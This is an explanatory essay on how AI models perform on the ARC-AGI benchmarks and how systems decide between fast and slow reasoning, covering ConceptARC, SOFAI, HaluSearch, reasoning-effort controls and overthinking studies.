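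OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the model's scores on the semi-private games with the standard harness and with a provider adapter, which preserves its reasoning between moves. The dollar figures cover the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
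| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

When Astra thought harder, it needed fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model, which made the test cheaper. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

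By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent without it, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 percent, and the best offline contest entry scored 72.56. The main results for the three versions are these:

| Version | Date | System | Score | Puzzles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Wind's program search | 20% | Private | Contest hardware |
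| 1 | Dec 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | Semi-private | $20 to $200 each |
| 2 | Nov 2025 | NVARC | 24% | Private | $0.20 each |
| 2 | Dec 2025 | Poetiq with GPT-5.2 | 75% | Public | Under $8 each |
| 2 | Dec 2026 | Chen | 91.25% | Private | Contest hardware |
| 3 | Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | Semi-private | $5,200 in total |
| 3 | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapter | 99.9% | Semi-private | $18,817 in total |
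| 3 | Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard | 81.2% | Semi-private | Not reported |

Scores on public puzzles are the weakest evidence, since a model may have been trained on those puzzles. Semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but companies' servers process them during testing. Only the offline contests use fully private puzzles.

The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand. By Chollet's definition, these systems are not equally intelligent. But cost is only a proxy for the priors and experience in his formula, because a language model that costs a few cents to run on a puzzle has already been trained on a large part of the internet.

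### A right answer from the wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't reveal which rule produced it, as the example of adding five shows. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy at the Santa Fe Institute, has led the main attempt to find out which rules solvers use. In 2023 she, Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard published ConceptARC, a set of puzzles much easier than Chollet's. It has 16 groups of ten puzzles, and each group is built around one idea, such as inside and outside, or same and different. A solver who has grasped "inside" should get most of that group right, whatever the shapes and colours. People scored 91 percent across all the groups, and GPT-4 scored 33 percent in a follow-up comparison.

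Two years later her group gave ConceptARC to newer models, including o3, and asked them to state each puzzle's rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's author intended, a different rule that happened to fit, or wrong. With the grids as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied far more often than people's did on surface features that happened to work. Accuracy alone therefore made the models look better at abstraction than they were.

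With the grids as images, accuracy dropped sharply, but many of the models' rules were still the intended ones, and the models often failed only in drawing the result. In this case, scoring only the output grids would have underestimated the models.

This is the best-designed evidence on the question, but a stated rule, like a chain of thought, may not be what led to the answer. A model that states the intended rule and then gets the grid wrong may never have used the rule to produce the grid. Researchers could test this by applying each stated rule to new grids and checking whether it predicts the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The models in the study also date from 2025, before the results that effectively ended ARC-AGI-2 as a challenge.

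### Solvers built on the two systems

Some researchers have built the dual-process idea into a solver directly. Joffe and Eliasmith wanted one that worked somewhat as a human mind does, and represented everything in a puzzle by long lists of numbers, or vectors. Binding combines two vectors into a new one that resembles neither, and addition puts several bound pairs together. Their illustration is a small dog:

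a = (SIZE bound with SMALL) + (SPECIES bound with DOG)

To find the animal's size, the program binds the vector a with the inverse of SIZE. The result is SMALL plus some noise, which the program removes by picking the most similar vector in its library. This mixes Sloman's two kinds of reasoning in one step, because SIZE works as a variable that anything can fill, and the program finds what fills it by similarity.

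The solver uses vectors to represent objects and to guide a search for the program that solves the puzzle. Its intuitions about where to search serve as System 1, and the search itself serves as System 2. It solved 10.8 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and 3 percent of the evaluation puzzles. It did better on simpler sets, scoring 94.5 percent on Sort-of-ARC and 83.1 percent on one-dimensional puzzles, where it beat GPT-4 with a tiny fraction of the computation. Its low ARC-AGI-1 scores show that a solver modelled on human thinking isn't necessarily good at what people are good at.

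In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for the shortest program that reproduces a puzzle's examples, and hand-written pattern-matchers suggest where to look. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds each on an ordinary processor, at a cost of $0.000035. Combining it with NVARC's neural network gave 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that the two approaches work better together. Chollet had predicted this too, but the much higher scores of 2026 came from systems in which a language model both makes the suggestions and writes the programs.

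### Is the test fair, and is it hard in the right way?

People see a grid at a glance, while a language model usually reads it row by row. In a grid 30 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 30 numbers apart. Critics blamed this format for models' early failures. Chollet replied in 2024 that models could read the grids well enough to solve familiar kinds of puzzles, so they failed on the others because those were new to them. The ConceptARC results support him only in part, because format does affect scores, though models do worse with images than with text. The text format can't have been an absolute barrier, because later models that read grids as text solved most of ARC-AGI-2.

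The objection about training is more serious. OpenAI had trained o3 on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Chollet replies that those puzzles exist to teach the format and the Core Knowledge, and that the hidden test puzzles use different rules. But Vakde notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so the rules aren't completely different. Developers can also generate thousands of similar puzzles to train on. In December 2025 ARC Prize found Gemini 3 Deep Think using the correct colour for each number code, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours, which suggests that its training included a good deal of ARC material.

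By Chollet's formula, the reasoning models owe some of their skill to their large amount of experience (E), so a high score means less than it would from a system that had seen only three examples. This doesn't mean they had memorised the answers, which were hidden. They may have learned a general method for this type of puzzle, as people do when they practise IQ tests.

The first set was vulnerable to brute-force search, as ARC Prize accepts. Together, the entries to the 2020 contest had solved 49 percent of its private puzzles, and most entries worked by trying huge numbers of programs. Chollet responded by filtering such puzzles out of ARC-AGI-2, though AlexNot's 13 percent suggests that a few got through. He also published costs next to scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". In ARC-AGI-3, each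 action lowers the score, so a player that tries everything does badly even if it eventually wins.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, raises a newer objection about what deserves credit for a result. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent is large, but the adapter supplies only the model's own earlier reasoning, not rules or strategies. A person who forgot every thought between moves, except for a few notes, would also play badly, and we wouldn't call ordinary memory an unfair aid. NVIDIA's system is harder to judge because it adds more than memory, and NVIDIA credits the system's design as well as the model.

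### Deliberation, abstraction or both?

Success on the static puzzles is fairly good evidence of abstraction, though the shortcuts that Mitchell's group found weaken it. It is poor evidence of deliberation. Vakde's network solved 44 percent of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without writing out any reasoning, and test-time training raised other networks above 50 percent. These networks learn a rule by adjusting their weights, which is more like practising a skill than thinking a problem through.

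The games are better evidence of deliberation. Frieder's agents try a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then record in files the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. They hold intermediate results and reason from suppositions, two of the marks of deliberate reasoning. Much of this happens outside the network, in files and programs, so it belongs to the agent as a whole. People also designed the Codex software the agent runs on. But the agents have no written procedure for choosing which guess to test next and rely on the model's judgment.

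Astra's two sets of scores come close to an experiment on whether the model's reasoning affects its moves. At high effort, its score on the same games fell from 99.9 to 54.8 percent when it lost its earlier reasoning and kept only its notes. The harnesses differ in other ways, since the adapter also compresses long conversations. Still, if the model had written its reasoning to justify moves it had already chosen, losing that reasoning should have made little difference.

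## Do models think longer when they need to?

GPT-6 Astra did better on the ARC games at higher reasoning effort, but ARC Prize's testers chose the effort level before each run, whereas people decide for themselves how long to think. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) measured how long players thought before moving in over 12 million online chess games. Players took longer in positions where extra thought was more useful, and stronger players did this more. If a model deliberates as people do, it should also think longer when extra thought is more useful, including on hard problems that look easy.

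### Who makes the choice

Users can make most commercial models think longer. According to IntuitionLabs, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each offer a control over reasoning, such as an effort level. A separate program can also send each question to a fast model or a slow one. Otherwise, the model determines how long it thinks, by producing a marker that ends its chain of thought. Training sets the probability of that marker, as it does for any other token.

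The effort setting that users control can have little effect on how long a model reasons. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem. On arithmetic, the chains of thought were about the same length at every setting, and on other tasks the differences were modest. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting only caps the length, and that training has already fixed how a model spreads its thinking across problems. This can't be true of every model, since higher effort helped Astra on the ARC games under the standard harness. But even when the setting works, the user has to choose it and may not know which questions are hard.

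### A supervisor for two solvers

Grady Booch, Francesca Rossi and colleagues introduced SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) in 2021. It is the best-known design with a separate part that decides whether to think longer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) calls this part metacognitive, meaning that it monitors and controls other thinking. A fast solver always answers first, drawing on past experience, and reports its confidence. A slow solver, such as a search program, runs only if the metacognitive part calls it. This is close to the default-interventionist model of human thinking.

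In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues tested the design on routes through a grid. The program can't see the goal or the forbidden cells and moves. Each move costs 4 points, each violation costs 50, and reaching the goal earns 10. Leaving out an occasional random choice, the program decides each move like this:

1. The fast solver proposes a move. The program's trust in it is the lower of two numbers, the solver's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no rule. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, trust is 0.6.
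2. The program accepts the move if trust is above a risk setting and the route so far is scoring about as well as usual. A trust of 0.6 passes when the setting is 0.5 and fails when it is 0.7.
3. If the move fails, the program divides the time the slow solver would probably take by the time left. With 50 milliseconds needed and 200 left, the cost is 0.25. If the cost is above 1, there isn't enough time, and the fast move stands.
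4. Otherwise, the program calls the slow solver if the expected improvement in score is at least as large as the cost.

Between routes, the program also replays some old problems with the slow solver alone and adjusts the comparison in step 4. The table shows averages over 500 routes on each of ten grids, using a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time.

| | Time per route | Score | Moves |
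|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
| Both, with the metacognitive part | 70 ms | −122 | 9.4 |

The combination of fast and slow solvers outperformed the slow solver alone and took less than a third of the time. Raising the risk setting from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of the moves from 22 to 34 percent and nearly halved the violations. As the program gained experience, it came to use the fast solver for most moves, provided that fewer than half of that solver's moves were random. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) describes the same shift as turning computationally intensive reasoning into quick responses, which is what practice does for people.

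The weak point is step 4, which uses past results to estimate how much the slow solver would help. The 2021 description assumes plenty of experience with exactly the same problem. A system can get that experience on a small grid, but not on an unfamiliar problem, which is the kind most likely to need deliberation.

In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) checked the answer itself instead of relying on past results. Their fast solver is an ordinary language model and their slow solver is a reasoning model. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Suppose the links are A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E, and the fast model colours A, C and E red and B and D blue. Four of the five links are fine, so the answer scores 0.8. A program reports that A and C clash, and the model tries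 again, perhaps making C green, which scores 1. If the model is still wrong after a set number of tries, or stops improving, the program calls the reasoning model. A small ordinary model with up to 15 tries solved more problems than the small reasoning model alone, both in colouring networks and in repairing faulty programs.

### A switch that learns from mistakes

Most questions have no such checker, so researchers have also trained models to predict when a quick answer will be wrong. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluSearch, a system for reducing the false statements that language models make. Its fast mode answers directly, while its slow mode uses a tree search that writes ten candidates for the next sentence, completes each one five times, and continues from the candidates whose completions look most reliable.

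HaluSearch uses a trained model, the switch, to choose between fast and slow modes. To train it on whole questions, the researchers had the language model answer them directly, then labelled each question "fast" if the answer was right and "slow" if it was wrong. To train it on single sentences, they gave GPT-4 the correct answer and had it score each sentence from 1 to 5 for the risk that the text would go on to contain false claims. They labelled a sentence "slow" if its score exceeded a threshold, γ. The switch first picks a mode for each new question. If it picks slow, it chooses again at each step of the search.

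On one set of factual questions, answering directly gave 35.6 percent accuracy. Searching every time raised accuracy to 42.6 percent and took 53.3 seconds per question. At the strictest setting, γ = 5, only the riskiest steps triggered a search, and accuracy was 37.6 percent at 25.4 seconds per question. This setting therefore cut the time by about half but kept only 2 of the 7 points gained by searching every time.

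The labels may be part of the reason. A wrong quick answer doesn't show that thinking longer would help. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 3 percent of questions correctly at once and 8.5 percent with the full search, so the extra thinking would have been wasted on nearly all the questions labelled "slow". A better label would compare the two modes on each question. SOFAI is designed to do this by estimating how much the slow solver would improve the answer.

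### Chain length and human response times

A reasoning model has no switch between fast and slow thinking, but its chains of thought may still get longer on problems where people slow down. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports an experiment that Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in 2025. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, drawn from seven types, and compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the models' chains. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most.

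For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and reached 0.97 between the averages for the seven kinds, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only seven points, which range from sums to visual puzzles. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, found that the effort of three leading models also predicted how long people took to make content moderation decisions. Both people and models put in more effort when the important features were the same across the options, which left less information for choosing between them.

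Hu and Wang summarise several objections from critics. Reasoning models write long chains even for 2 + 2, so chain length might reflect a wordy habit. The text might also misrepresent the computation, and two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Hu and Wang's results count against the first objection. People take longer over sums that involve carrying when the numbers appear as digits, but not reliably longer when they appear as words. The lengths of gpt-oss-120b's chains followed the same pattern, which a habit of wordiness would not produce.

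A simpler explanation for much of the correlation is that hard problems often have more steps. A model that writes out every step will write more for 34 × 27 than for 3 × 4 without deciding how much effort to use. The chess players did something more demanding, spending time according to how much it would help.

Wang similarly distinguishes registering that a problem is difficult from deciding whether more work on it is worthwhile. On visual puzzles, the length of five reasoning models' chains correlated only weakly with the time people took (0.16 to 0.30). The models seem to register difficulty to some extent, but their failed chains tended to be longer than their successful ones, so there is little sign that they allocate effort well.

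### Thinking too long

Easy questions show the problem most clearly. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) introduces S1-Bench, a set of English and Chinese questions that ordinary language models can easily answer. The questions are clear and contain no deliberate traps like the one in the bat-and-ball problem, so models have no such trap to justify double-checking their answers.

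A model can also write more for one part of a task than for the whole task. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add numbers and then square the result. Its accuracy was 12.5 percent lower on the two-step task.

Extra thinking can make answers worse as well as waste time. Experienced golfers play worse when they focus on their swing, and models sometimes do worse at theory of mind when they reason at length. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of questions about what characters believe and want. The hardest set, HiToM, nests beliefs up to four deep, as in "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carl thinks Dee thinks the pumpkin is?" Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run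 with reasoning on or off, so each can be tested both ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM (nested beliefs) | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| ToMBench (many mental states) | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent on HiToM, a test of reasoning about other minds, at its lowest effort and 69.3 percent at its highest. Gong and colleagues suggest that long reasoning of this kind goes wrong because the intermediate steps are hard to check, so a model abandons a good first answer.

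The token limit may explain part of the result. The researchers capped answers at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters, wherever a model supported a cap. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM peaked in reasoning chains of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some chains may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose to 70.6 percent when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Removing the answer options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9 to 69.1 percent, apparently because it no longer searched for ways to justify one option or another.

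Whatever the cause, choosing the right mode for each question would have helped. On the most deeply nested questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it and 39 only without it. Always reasoning gives 107 correct answers and never reasoning gives 97, while a perfect choice of mode would give 146. The achievable number is probably lower, since some of those answers must be lucky guesses.

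The researchers tried a crude stopping rule that ended a model's reasoning and made it answer once it had written "wait" more than a certain number of times. One model built from DeepSeek-R1's outputs went from 57.1 to 70.1 percent on HiToM, but Qwen3-32B gained only 0.2 points, and the rule made little difference on the easier test sets.

### Training a model to be fast or slow

Developers can also train a model to generally favor intuitive or reflective answers. For *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a reflective one of about the same length. If the question is whether you will ace an interview, the intuitive answer is a confident yes, and the reflective one recommends preparing. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer one style or the other.

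Training towards reflective answers raised Llama's accuracy on simple addition and subtraction problems from 82.5 to 89.9 percent, while training towards intuitive answers lowered it to 80.8. On a test of everyday reasoning, reflective training lowered accuracy from 67.6 to 60.9 percent and intuitive training raised it slightly, to 68.2. With a second training method, reflective training lowered accuracy on that test by only 0.2 points, so the harm from reflection may depend on the method. The benefits of intuition were small with both methods.

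Accuracy shifted smoothly from one extreme to the other as the mix of the two styles changed. Developers can therefore set the balance, but the same balance applies to every question. A model trained to be careful with sums is also more hesitant about everyday matters, and nothing in its training teaches it to tell the two apart.

### Has the switch problem gone away?

The machine designs use different signals from the one in De Neys's model of people.

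| Design | Signal | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| De Neys's model of people | Two intuitions of similar strength | Starts and stops deliberation |
| SOFAI | Low confidence or a poor record, weighed against cost | Calls the slow solver |
| Khandelwal and colleagues' version | An answer that fails a check | Another try, then the slow solver |
| HaluSearch | A learned prediction that the fast answer will be wrong | Starts a search and reconsiders at each step |
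| The "wait" rule | Many signs of hesitation in the text | Stops the reasoning |

The closest match to De Neys's signal could be computed for any language model by applying his formula to the probabilities of the model's two likeliest answers. Lampinen and colleagues used the gap between those probabilities to measure confidence. If a model gives "10 cents" 60 percent and "5 cents" 30 percent, its uncertainty is 1 − (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.7. But uncertainty is also high when a model has no idea and spreads its probability over a hundred answers, and in that case it may lack a fact that thinking can't supply. If the model gives "10 cents" 95 percent and "5 cents" 3 percent, its uncertainty is only 0.08, which is low even though this is the sort of problem that deliberation is for.

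The switch problem is how a thinker can tell that a quick answer is wrong without already having the right one. HaluSearch's switch does this to a degree, without a rival answer to compare, because it has learned which questions tend to get wrong answers. It learned this from thousands of examples that GPT-4 had marked against the correct answers. De Neys accepts that the problem doesn't arise when someone else points out the mistake, as GPT-4's marking did during training. Reasoning models are in a similar position, since the rewards that shape how long they think depend on whether their answers were right.

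Learned switches therefore move the problem into training, where an answer key solves it. This works for questions that resemble the training examples. It also supports the commentators who suggested that people need only a feeling that a problem calls for algebra, because predicting trouble is evidently enough to start deliberation. But if a new trap looks like an easy question, the model will think about it only briefly.

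Checking an answer comes closer to overcoming De Neys's objection to a low-effort monitor, because it works on problems that nobody has seen before. The objection assumes that the monitor has to find the better answer, but a check can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. Adding up the prices rules out 10 cents for the ball without revealing that the answer is 5. However, somebody has to supply the check, and Khandelwal and colleagues needed a different one for each kind of problem.

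None of these experiments directly tested whether a model's effort depends on how hard a problem is or how hard it looks. Researchers could test this by pairing hard problems that look easy with easy ones that look hard, matching the number of steps a full solution takes, and comparing the lengths of the model's chains of thought.
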